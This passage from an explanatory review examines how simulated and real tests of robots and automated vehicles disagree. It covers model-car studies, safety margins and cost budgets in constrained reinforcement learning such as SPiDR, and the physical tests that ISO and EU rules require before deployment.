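Full-size tests are expensive, so Stocco and colleagues used a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale remote-controlled car that can steer itself using a camera. They tested three neural network designs, whose only task was to keep the car on an 11 m track. Without any disturbance, all three could complete 50 laps in simulation and on the real track.

The researchers then altered the camera images during the drive. They applied 285 combinations of network and image disturbance, such as blur, noise or artificial fog at various strengths, and 36 combinations with adversarial patterns, which are small changes to an image calculated to make a network steer wrongly. Each combination ran for one lap in simulation and one on the real track. A severity score recorded whether the car left the track, whether it recovered, and how early it failed:

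| Altered images | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise, fog and similar | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Adversarial patterns | 56% | 44% | 0% |

The simulator was therefore more often too lenient with ordinary disturbances and never too lenient with adversarial ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that natural variation and noise in real images make the adversarial patterns less effective. Making the simulator stricter overall could not correct both errors, because it was already too strict with adversarial disturbances.

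Of 86 combinations that succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the real track. To predict such failures, the researchers measured the network's uncertainty in simulation by randomly switching off parts of it and recording how much its steering varied. Real-track tests of only the 42 combinations with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 failures. The other four were among the remaining 44 combinations, so this method can help decide what to test first but cannot justify leaving the rest untested.

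The study's main weakness is that the researchers trained one set of networks on simulated images and another on real ones. Differences between the two sets may have caused some of the mismatches, as in Xiao and colleagues' comparison of robot arms.

### The same driving systems in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided this weakness by running the same driving systems in every kind of test. They compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed reality with real driving, but did not include hardware-in-the-loop. Their Donkey Car carried a camera and a depth sensor with a range of up to 5 m. They tested two systems:

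- The camera system was a single neural network that turned images directly into driving commands. It had learned from 50 laps of real driving.
- The depth system grouped distance readings into obstacles, planned a path around them and steered along it.

The easy course had two obstacles on straight sections. On the hard course, one obstacle stood in a bend and another immediately after it, which left less time to react. A third course was in another room, whose floor, lane markings and background differed from those in the network's training images. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

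| System and course | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

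Across all rows, there were 7 failures in 29 real runs and 5 in 29 software-in-the-loop (fully simulated) runs. No combination of system and course failed in both, despite the similar totals. The simulated and real results therefore agreed only where neither car failed, in tests that were easy for that system.

The camera system's simulated failures on the hard course did not recur in real driving. The system had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked very different. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing did not help because the car physically moved but the network still received simulated images.

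In the new room, the camera system passed every simulated run but failed every real one. The researchers think the simulator's unchanging images hid the effect of the unfamiliar surroundings. They did not test this separately, and it does not fully explain why the same network handled simulated images here but not on the hard course.

Simulation also gave false confidence in the depth system on the hard course. The real sensor detected obstacles late, while the simulated readings were ideal. To check this, the researchers bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' exact positions. The real car then passed all eight runs, as did the simulated one. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing reproduced two failures, but in one the car hit a different obstacle, and in the other it left the lane in a different part of the course. Comparing only failure rates would therefore have overstated how well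 this method reproduced the real failures.

Mixed-reality tests, in which the real sensors recorded the room and software added the obstacles, produced the same number of failures as real driving in every row of the table. Mixed-reality images of obstacles scored 0.93 for structural similarity to real images, compared with 0.21 for simulated images, where 1 means identical in structure. On the hard course, the depth system hit the same obstacle in mixed reality as in real driving, although it left the lane at slightly different points.

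This is encouraging, but the samples are small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. The position errors of virtual obstacles also grew with distance. For a single obstacle, the depth readings were off by 3 cm at 40 cm and by 12 cm at 160 cm. Those errors could matter in a test that depends on when the car first detects something.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same steering commands, it turned left with a radius of about 1 m, while the real car needed 1.8 m. Right turns matched much better, probably because the simulator had been calibrated using right turns.

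The simulated braking distance was 12.2% too short, which makes the car look safer than it is. This error may also hide two larger ones. The simulated car approached the braking point at about 0.29 m/s, compared with 0.43 m/s for the real car. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so equally strong brakes should have stopped the simulated car in less than half the real distance. Its brakes therefore seem to have been too weak, but its lower speed more than made up for this. An engineer who validated only the braking distance could miss both errors, which might not cancel out at another speed.

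Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that differences in sensing affected the results more than differences in motion. That may not hold for every car, because their model car drove slowly on simple indoor courses, where weak braking mattered less than it would at 20 m/s. They also ran the driving software on the same desktop computer in all four kinds of test, and motion-capture cameras gave the depth system the car's position. This made the comparison fairer, but it excluded failures caused by a slow onboard computer or poor positioning. They acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have enlarged the differences. They expect similar problems, though of a different size, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators.

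### Why realistic images are not enough

Few studies trace a simulator's errors all the way to a wrong verdict. In their 2026 review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 76% try to reduce the reality gap and 94% report some kind of validation or measurement. The second figure sounds reassuring, but only 132 studies, or 56%, compare simulation directly with reality, and such a comparison may cover no more than the images. The review groups most measurements into four families:

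| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings and perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed and path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies combine at least two of these families, nine combine at least three, and three combine all four. Only eight studies include pass/fail results or disengagements, in which the system hands over control or a person takes over. Even a study that covers several families may not examine whether an error in one causes an error in another.

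Lambertenghi and colleagues write that an inaccurate sensor reading may change how the car drives, and that this change may alter the verdict. More realistic images therefore do not establish that simulated and real verdicts agree. In the braking example, a simulator with perfect images but the wrong friction value would still pass a car that crashes in reality. Cartoon-like images could still lead to the right verdict if the car detected the obstacle at the right distance and the simulator's physics were correct.

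The model cars provide real examples of both links. Stocco and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the steering commands in simulation and reality, but the cars' positions on the track did differ. Measuring only the commands would have missed this. In the 2025 tests, the verdicts in simulation and reality matched on the easy course despite errors in turning and braking.

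Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to test the whole chain in one experiment and publish how often each combination of simulated and real verdicts occurs. The track results for the Lincoln already provide these counts. In 23 runs, the simulator correctly predicted 5 failures and 14 passes, and it produced 3 false alarms and 1 case of false confidence. The review also recommends separating routine situations from those close to the pass/fail boundary, because easy tests can inflate the agreement. United Nations guidelines already cover how to assess virtual testing tools, but Lambertenghi and colleagues still see a need for measurable criteria for specific claims.

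Checking a simulated failure in a second simulator is cheaper than testing it physically. *SimFusion* (2026) searches for failures with both a fast, simple simulator and a slower, more detailed one. Because the simple simulator's results may be unreliable, the researchers repeated every failure it produced in the detailed one. This can remove some false alarms, but both simulators may model friction or pedestrians incorrectly in the same way. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical results.

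Their review covers only peer-reviewed research in English since 2018 and leaves out industrial reports, so companies may have better evidence than it suggests. But company records have limits too. In Schwall and colleagues' study of Waymo's test drives, for example, the operators' takeovers changed what happened next, so the simulations can't be checked against real outcomes.

### When the deployed car follows tighter limits

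An operator can compensate for a known weakness of the car or the simulator by letting the car drive in fewer conditions than it did in simulation. It can restrict the car's speed, the weather in which it drives, or the area it serves. Engineers call the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work its operational design domain.

In the braking example, an operator worried about wet roads could solve the stopping-distance formula for the highest speed at which the car still stops in time. With a deceleration of 5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and an obstacle at 40 m, this gives 17.7 m/s, or about 64 km/h. A limit of 17 m/s would leave a margin of 2.6 m. The operator could also keep the 20 m/s limit but let the car drive only on dry roads, or only on routes where it can see farther ahead.

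These restrictions complicate the comparison with simulation. Suppose a developer simulates 500 encounters on dry roads and 500 on wet ones. The car fails 5 of the dry encounters and 100 of the wet ones, or 10.5% overall. The operator then allows it to drive only on dry roads, where it fails in 1% of similar encounters. The simulated failure rate for dry roads was also 1%, but comparing the real rate with the overall simulated rate makes the simulator appear to exaggerate the risk about tenfold. The developer should compare the real results only with the dry simulations. Even a perfect match would provide no evidence about the wet ones, so the operator would need new tests before allowing the car to drive on wet roads.

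A lower speed limit also needs its own simulated tests, because a slower car stays in other people's way for longer. This happened with Wang and colleagues' four-legged robot.

Test sites also restrict speed. The part of GoMentum Station that Fremont and colleagues used has a limit of 30 mph (13.4 m/s). At that speed, the car in the braking example needs about 18 m to stop at 8 m/s² and about 25 m at 5 m/s². A test with the obstacle at 40 m would therefore not reveal the friction error, but one with the obstacle at 20 m would.

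## How much stricter should a simulated limit be?

A robot that stays within a limit in simulation may exceed it on hardware, so an engineer can set a stricter limit in the simulator and keep the difference as a margin. The margin needs to be large enough to keep the real robot safe without making it slow or useless. Researchers have studied how to choose the margin mainly for policies that learn by trial and error, where the limit applies to a running total of unsafe behaviour.

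### Cost budgets

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy earns reward for useful actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate tally of costs for unsafe behaviour. Training must keep the expected total cost within a cost budget *d*:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Here *J* is the expected total reward of policy π, and *C* is its expected total cost. A policy that exceeds the budget fails, regardless of its reward.

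The designer decides what counts as a cost. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) assigns a four-legged robot a cost of 1 for every time step in which any joint is in the outermost quarter of its range, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the robot may have a joint in that zone for up to a tenth of the steps on average.

Because the budget is an average, it still allows very bad runs. A policy that incurs no penalty in nine runs out of ten and a penalty of 100 in the tenth also meets a budget of 10. That may be acceptable for wear on a joint, but not for collisions with people.

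Meeting the budget in simulation guarantees nothing about the real robot unless we know something about how the simulation differs from reality. Training calculates *C* with simulated physics, but the same policy reaches different states under real physics. If a robot's brakes always work in simulation but fail in reality, its policy could have a simulated cost of zero and still cause a collision in every real run.

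### The simplest correction

Suppose the simulator is wrong by at most *e* at each step. More precisely, for every state and action, the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next differ by at most *e* in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose also that the cost per step lies between 0 and 1 and that both robots start in the same state. The correction then takes three steps to derive:

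1. One can pair the simulated and real robots so that, as long as they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − *e*.
2. After *t* moves, the probability that they have separated is therefore at most *te*. Their expected costs at that point differ by at most *te*, since no single cost exceeds 1.
3. Adding up these differences over a run of *H* steps gives

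$$|C_{\text{real}} - C_{\text{sim}}| \le e\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (H-1)) = \frac{eH(H-1)}{2}$$

With *e* = 0.001 and *H* = 100, the difference is at most 4.95. A developer with a real budget of 10 should therefore train with a simulated budget of 10 − 4.95 = 5.05.

The result grows with the square of the run's length because an early error can affect every later step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this kind of calculation exaggerates how errors add up. The probability of having separated can't exceed 1, but *te* can. Using 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵗ instead gives their tighter bound:

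$$|C_{\text{real}} - C_{\text{sim}}| \le H - \frac{1-(1-e)^H}{e}$$

The improvement is small when the simulator is good and large only when both bounds are useless:

| Error per step, *e* | Steps, *H* | Real budget | Simple correction | Tighter correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 4.95 | 4.79 |
| 0.002 | 100 | 10 | 9.90 | 9.28 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 | 499.5 | 367.7 |

In the second row, an error of 0.2% per step uses up almost the whole budget. In the third row, the run is ten times as long and the budget ten times as large as in the first, but the correction is far larger than the budget, so no simulated budget, not even zero, would guarantee that the real robot complies.

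### Why the correction is seldom usable

Nobody can improve the tighter bound without assuming more about the robot, because one simple case reaches it exactly. In that case, the simulated robot never makes a mistake, while the real one has a probability *e* of making one at each step. The real robot never recovers from its first mistake, so it incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from training better simulators rather than from tighter analysis of the gap.

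Most robots do recover from errors. If the real robot recovered after five steps on average, an error of 0.001 per step would add only about 0.5 to the cost over 100 steps, roughly a tenth of the correction. The developer would have given up nearly half the budget to guard against a robot that never recovers.

Measuring *e* is also difficult because total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the simulator always moves a gripper to exactly 1.000 m and the real gripper always stops at 1.001 m, the two never reach the same state, so *e* is 1, its largest possible value. The formula treats this harmless 1 mm error the same as a gripper moving in the wrong direction.

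The limit on *e* must also hold for every state and action. Suppose the only error is a wheel slip that the simulator leaves out. To show with 95% confidence that the wheel slips less than once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer would need about 3,000 attempts without a slip, all from the same state and with the same action. Repeating this for thousands of states is impractical, and some states are too dangerous to test.

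Real measurements can reduce the correction if engineers know which properties of the robot are uncertain. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) uses real data to estimate a compact description of the robot's dynamics. It proves that the real cost is at most *d* + *Lε*, where *ε* is the average error of that estimate and *L* is how strongly the cost depends on the estimate. More data should reduce *ε*, but the developer still has to find *L*.

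### Safe on average across many worlds

Domain randomisation avoids calculating a correction. The developer varies properties such as friction, mass and motor strength during training, in the hope that the real world resembles some of the simulated ones. In the usual version, the policy has to meet the budget on average across these worlds.

Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 10 and trains on three equally common kinds of floor. The costs and rewards are invented:

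| Policy | Cost on a dry floor | Cost on a polished floor | Cost on a wet floor | Average cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 6 | 19 | 9 | 100 |
| Careful | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.7 | 70 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training would choose the fast policy, which has the highest reward and an average cost below 10. If the real floor is wet, this policy's cost is nearly twice the budget in a typical run. Good results on dry floors offset bad ones on wet floors in the average, but the robot's owner may have only a wet floor.

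Averaging is only part of the problem, because every simulated world may understate the risk. In an example by As and colleagues, every simulated world is close to the real one, but domain randomisation still always chooses an unsafe policy. The robot picks one of two actions, each of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. In one version, the riskier action leads there with a probability of 55% in every simulated world and 60% in reality, and the other action with a probability of 50% in simulation and 55% in reality. If the budget allows exactly 55%, training picks the riskier action because it earns more reward, and the real robot exceeds the budget. No mixture of the simulated worlds could reveal this.

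Training in a wider range of simulated conditions may not be enough either. The same researchers trained a simulated race car with a throttle setting that varied from 0.4 to 0.6, then widened the range in stages to 0.1–0.9. The car still exceeded its safety limit in the more detailed simulator they used for testing.

### SPiDR: charging for disagreement

SPiDR keeps domain randomisation but makes the robot pay for actions whose results the simulators disagree about. It starts from a bound that, unlike total variation, takes distance into account:

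$$C_{\text{real}} \le \overline{C}_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\overline{W}$$

The first term on the right is the average cost across the simulated worlds. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulated outcomes must move to match the real ones, so the gripper's one-millimetre error counts as only 0.001 m. The bar means an average over the worlds and the states the policy visits. *L* limits how quickly the future cost can change between nearby states. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later costs less weight.

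Nobody can calculate *W* without real data, so SPiDR replaces it with something a simulator can supply:

1. The robot takes an action in one of the randomised worlds, and the simulator records the ordinary cost *c*.
2. Several other copies of the simulator, with different physical parameters, receive the same state and action. Each predicts the next state.
3. The software calculates the variance of these predictions for each part of the state, such as position or speed, and adds the variances to get the disagreement *v*.
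4. It charges the robot *c* + *λv*, where *λ* sets how heavily disagreement counts.
5. An ordinary constrained learning method then trains the policy to keep the total of these charges within the original budget.

Suppose three simulators predict that a car will be moving at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 m/s after it brakes hard. The variance is 0.027, so with *λ* = 10 the penalty for disagreement is 0.27. If the predictions after gentle braking are 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02 m/s, the penalty is only 0.0027. Over 20 stops, the penalties would take up 5.3 of a budget of 10 with hard braking and 0.05 with gentle braking. SPiDR therefore tightens the budget most for policies that rely on simulation where its predictions are least certain.

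### What the proof assumes

As and colleagues prove that the trained policy stays within the budget in reality if the extra charge is at least as large as the error term in the bound. The proof assumes that small changes in the state cause only limited changes in future cost, that the simulation error is finite, and that some policy can meet the stricter requirement.

A separate theorem connects the error to the disagreement *v*. With high probability, the Wasserstein distance is at most a multiple of *v*, plus a term for the remaining mismatch, plus terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows. The bound requires the real dynamics to lie close to the mixture of simulated ones, which nobody can check inside the simulator. If an event is possible on the real robot but impossible in every simulated world, the theorem's measure of closeness becomes infinite and the theorem guarantees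 nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount. Otherwise, the disagreement could be close to zero while all the simulators are wrong. The paper describes this assumption as mild because many real systems are noisy. But noise in the predictions doesn't show that they are centred on the right value, so the developer still has to trust the range of simulators.

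### SPiDR in simulation and on two robots

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR by training in one simulator and testing in another, on six tasks that included a walking humanoid, a running four-legged robot and a race car. They compared it with training in a single simulated world, with ordinary domain randomisation, and with RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe learning. They trained each method five times from different random starting points. SPiDR's average cost stayed within the budget in all six tasks, while single-world training and domain randomisation exceeded it in all six. On the race car, where the training simulator left out tyre forces that the test simulator included, only SPiDR stayed within the budget.

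In the three tasks where the researchers varied the number of simulators, eight were enough to keep the cost within the budget. Using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

They then moved to hardware, without further training:

| | Remote-controlled race car | Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of cost | Hitting obstacles, with faster impacts costing more, and leaving the arena | Joints near the ends of their range |
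| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| SPiDR | Within budget | Within budget |
| Domain randomisation | Within budget in simulation, far above it in reality | Within budget in simulation, far above it in reality |

The stricter policies did not perform noticeably worse. On the race car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomisation lost similar amounts of reward when they moved to the real robot. SPiDR completed all its Go1 trials without falling, whereas RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU had trained in a single simulated world, and As and colleagues suggest that it might do better with domain randomisation.

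These results are useful because few studies measure the same safety cost in simulation and on hardware. But five or ten trials can reveal a large violation much more reliably than a small one, and an average within the budget does not show that every run was safe.

The researchers also tried simply lowering the race car's simulated budget to 7.5 and then to 0. The real cost fell but stayed above the real budget. With a simulated budget of 0, the learning method found no policy that met the limit even in simulation. The researchers add that a single lower budget applies the same caution everywhere, including in situations the simulator predicts well. In a simulated task where a cart balances a pole, for example, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright and the cart pushed hard.

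With SPiDR, the developer still has to decide how strict to be by choosing *λ*. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the added penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then lowering it in trials on the real robot until the real cost approaches the budget. They describe the method as safe from the first deployment if the initial *λ* is large enough. The proof replaces the unknown *e* with *λ*, and the developer has to judge from knowledge of the simulator how large *λ* must be.

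### Training for the worst world

A developer can require the policy to meet the budget in every simulated world instead of on average. In the example with three floors, this rules out the fast policy and leaves the careful one, which has a cost of 9 on the wet floor. The result depends on which worlds the developer includes. If the developer adds an icy floor where the careful policy has a cost of 14, only standing still meets the budget.

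Searching for the worst world is harder than averaging because training has to look for a good policy and a bad world at the same time. Some methods create the bad conditions artificially. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* replaces the recorded results of the robot's actions with worst-case ones during training, without changing how the robot collects its data. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, disturb the actions themselves. In one version, an opponent controls part of each action and tries to raise the cost, and a number α sets the size of that part.

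Zubia and colleagues prove that a policy is safe in the new environment if it was safe in training under every change of physics up to a certain size δ. The developer then has to set α, a margin like *λ* in SPiDR, so that it protects against changes up to δ. Zubia and colleagues note that the right α can be derived from theory only in special cases, so they compare different values by experiment.

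They also observe that doing nothing is often safe in every possible world, so they reward their policy for moving to keep it from learning to stay still. If δ is too large, there may be no useful policy that meets the requirement. A more practical objection, raised by As and colleagues, is that worst-case methods usually require developers to change much of their training software. SPiDR changes only how the simulator calculates costs, although its penalty is also based on a worst-case error. Both approaches limit the average cost within a world, so neither guarantees that any single run will be safe.

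### Correcting actions while the robot runs

Safety filters, such as the one Römer and colleagues tested, use current sensor readings, so they can react to situations that training did not cover.

A filter that uses a model to predict what an action will do has its own sim-to-real gap. Suppose the filter must keep a robot at least 0.5 m from people, and its model predicts that the robot will stop within 0.3 m. The robot therefore brakes when a stationary person is 0.8 m away. If it actually needs 0.45 m to stop, it ends up only 0.35 m from the person. Braking 0.15 m earlier would correct this, but the engineer has to know the real stopping distance.

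The error can also make a safety filter correct an action in the wrong direction. The filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) estimates how a small change to the action would affect safety, then makes the smallest correction that meets its safety condition. The paper warns that a mismatch between the model and the robot can make the direction of this correction inconsistent. For instance, a filter might steer a skidding robot left when that makes it slide closer to a person. The paper's alternative learns the safety of each action directly, without using the model to predict the next state.

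In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained an earlier safety estimate of this kind on some tasks and used it to restrict the robot's behaviour while it learned others. They reported substantially fewer falls and dropped objects than with standard methods. But like a model, an estimate learned from one set of tasks can be wrong in another.

A filter and a stricter training limit work well together. The stricter limit makes the policy rely less on the filter, and the filter handles some of the errors that use up the margin.

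### The price of strictness

A small margin can slow a robot considerably. In the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring, a robot could approach a person at 1.48 m/s from a metre away and at 0.69 m/s from half a metre. Adding a margin of 20 cm to the required distance lowers those speeds to 1.19 and 0.31 m/s. With a margin of 34 cm, the robot has to stand still whenever a person comes within half a metre, so it might never get past anyone in a narrow corridor.

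Wang and colleagues found that moving more slowly is not always safer, so a developer who tightens one limit should check whether the robot breaks other limits more often.

Strict training can also leave a policy unprepared for failure. A robot that learns to stay 1.5 m from everyone seldom comes within 0.5 m of a person, so it has little practice at responding when somebody steps out of a doorway right in front of it. Tests under the same strict limit would rarely reveal this weakness, because the simulated robot rarely gets that close to anyone in them either. Zubia and colleagues suggest that a policy that explores and takes more risks can sometimes be more useful for training another policy than an overly cautious one, and can lead to a lower total cost.

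Developers can reduce this problem by starting some simulated runs with the limit already violated, such as with a person too close or a wheel slipping, and scoring how well the robot recovers. These runs need a separate score because the robot would otherwise fail before it had done anything.

### Errors nobody thought to model

A serious objection to all these methods is that developers can vary only the properties they think of. If every simulator leaves out the same part of the robot, the simulators will agree, so SPiDR will add only a small penalty for the error.

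*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) describes such an omission. Robot arms had to handle a component without crushing or tearing its handles, so the researchers limited the grippers' movement to 2 cm, which kept the force below 30 newtons in simulation. But the simulated gripper lacked a coupler that the real one had, and policies that did well in simulation could still press too hard when run on the real arms. The researchers reduced the limit to 1.5 cm and 1 cm, trained the policy for another 200,000 steps at these limits, and report that this prevented damage in the real runs.

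The case supports the objection, because the researchers discovered that the simulator lacked the coupler only when they used the real robot. But a plain margin, such as a shorter permitted movement, reduces the force whatever the cause of the error, whereas domain randomisation that varied only friction and mass might have missed the coupler. The margin works only if it exceeds the total error, which the researchers could not have measured in a simulator without the coupler.

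SPiDR's simulated tests suggest that a margin for known errors can cover some unknown ones. The running four-legged robot, for example, stayed within its budget in simulations with different floor friction and body density, although neither had varied in training. But the researchers chose those differences, so the tests do not show how large an unexpected error on a real robot might be.

A developer can base the margin on measured errors instead. Suppose engineers perform 19 movements both in the simulator and on the robot, and record how much each real peak force exceeds the simulated one. If the next movement is of the same kind, the chance that its error will be larger than all 19 is at most 5%. Subtracting the largest measured error from the force limit therefore gives a reasonable first simulated limit. This margin also accounts for unexplained errors. The engineers have to repeat the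 measurements after training under the new limit, because the robot will then move differently.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use data from the real environment, rather than the simulated margin, to decide whether a new policy is safe. A policy already known to be safe keeps working in the real environment, and the software reweights its recorded runs by how likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions. The software then calculates an upper limit on the new policy's expected cost, and the new policy takes over only if that limit is within the real budget.

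A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it can increase the amount of real data the test needs. That amount depends on how far the new policy's cost is below the budget. When the recorded costs vary a lot, halving that distance can roughly quadruple the data required. A stricter simulated budget then saves real testing time, and a mistake in choosing it leads to more data collection or a rejected policy, which is much better than an accident.

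The method requires a safe starting policy, a new policy that acts similarly enough for the old records to be informative, and real conditions that stay the same. Tangri and Calliess tested it on three tasks in which a second simulator stood in for the real world. Their method met the budget in all three and earned more reward than SPiDR, which also met it. They point out that their method, unlike SPiDR's penalty, did not have to be tuned for each environment.

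## What must be shown outside the simulator before deployment?

Before a robot or automated vehicle works near people, its developer has to demonstrate some safety properties on real hardware, however good the simulated results are. ISO 10218 requires measurements of contact force and pressure for industrial robots that may touch people. European Union law lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence that an automated vehicle is safe, but forbids approval based on simulation alone.

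### Measuring contact on the finished robot

The force and pressure limits in ISO 10218-2 are only guidance, but measuring force and pressure is compulsory, and the measurement must include the tool and the task. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standard treats a robot arm as partly completed machinery, which becomes a working system only when an integrator builds it into an application. The arm's manufacturer cannot measure the contact force of a gripper that is added later.

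Force and pressure need separate measurements, because a sharp edge can exceed the pressure limit even when the force is permitted. A typical measuring device replaces the body part with a spring of similar stiffness and a force sensor, and a thin film on the surface records the pressure. Kirschner and colleagues fixed the device in place, which represents the severe case of a trapped hand. The sensor also has to be fast, because the force in the hand collision calculated earlier peaks about 10 ms after contact. A sensor that takes 100 readings a second could miss that peak, just as a coarse simulator can.

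The result also depends on where the robot strikes the device. Kirschner and colleagues tested at two points, and an integrator who measured only at the outer one would have approved three arms that press too hard at the point nearer the centre. The integrator therefore has to find the combination of posture, speed, payload and edge that produces the highest force or pressure in a plausible contact.

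### Which vehicle tests must be physical?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. Approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and the approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. On a test track, these include:

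- keeping to a lane for at least five minutes, including with another vehicle close beside
- changing lanes, if the vehicle can do so
- avoiding people, vehicles and objects, such as a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h or a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h
- not braking hard for something harmless, such as a manhole lid or a small branch
- following a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops
- reacting when another vehicle cuts in, or when the vehicle ahead swerves and reveals an obstacle

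On the road, the vehicle must handle junctions, roundabouts, traffic signs, roadworks and parking. The authority skips a test if the situation is outside the vehicle's operational design domain.

The manhole test matters because a car that brakes unnecessarily can cause a rear-end collision. A simulator with ideal sensors is unlikely to reveal this fault, since its sensors never register a manhole cover as an obstacle.

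Several rules make it harder to pass by preparing for one convenient test. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature. The track's friction and other characteristics must match the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, and the tests must cover different environmental conditions. These rules could expose the friction error in the earlier braking example, but only if the authority includes a surface as slippery as any the car may drive on. Soft dummies may replace people if the car's sensors respond to them as they would to people.

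The list of tests doesn't specify how many times to repeat each one. This is a weakness because results can vary widely between runs of the same encounter, as they did in Fremont and colleagues' track tests. A single pass shows that the car can handle the situation but is weak evidence of how often it will.

### How must a manufacturer validate its simulator?

No authority can test every combination of weather, traffic and road on a track. For conditions within the operational design domain that the physical tests leave out, the manufacturer still has to demonstrate that the vehicle stays under safe control, and simulation can contribute to this. The European Commission first requires evidence that the simulator is credible for that purpose:

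1. The manufacturer states what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where its limits lie.
2. Engineers check the code for errors, estimate numerical errors, and search for inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic.
3. They vary the inputs to find those that affect the results most, such as tyre grip or sensor range.
4. They compare simulated and real measurements, such as detection rates, positions, speeds or the moment when braking starts, and show that the differences stay within a threshold.
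5. They calculate how uncertainty in the data, parameters and structure of the model affects the results, and add a safety margin if necessary.

Suppose a simulated car drives at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 40 m away. The best estimates are a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², so the car stops after 36.7 m, or 3.3 m before the obstacle. Measurements on the real car show that the reaction may take up to 0.6 seconds and the deceleration may be as low as 7 m/s². With both at their worst, the stopping distance is

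$$20 \times 0.6 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7} = 40.6\ \text{m}$$

The engineers therefore need a margin of 3.9 m to cover the uncertainty. The simulated car passes a test that only requires it to avoid a collision, but it fails once they include the margin.

The regulation sets no accuracy threshold. The manufacturer sets one and must justify why it is acceptable for the purpose of the test. The authority must assess the documentation and can choose to run physical tests of the complete simulator. This allows very different kinds of simulators, but makes the outcome depend heavily on how critically the authority reads the justification.

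Manufacturers can also choose whether to validate the sensor model, the vehicle model or the whole system. The suggested measures do not include how often simulated and real tests give the same verdict. A manufacturer could apparently meet the requirements without counting cases of false confidence, a count that Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish.

The validation scenarios must also be sufficient for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios, which may be impossible to prove. In *MANIGUARD*'s robot tests, for instance, the average simulated and real violation rates were close until the researchers changed the scenes. Testing a sample of new scenarios on hardware can make such a failure less likely but cannot rule it out in untested scenarios.

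The documentation forms a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer must maintain for as long as it uses the simulator. The manufacturer must store every simulator version that produced certification data and be able to trace each result to its set-up. If the simulator uses random numbers, engineers must be able to repeat a run exactly. The UN's rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, also contain one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of simulators.

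### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Because countries belong to different UN vehicle agreements, there are two legal texts, a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the UN Regulation as number 185.

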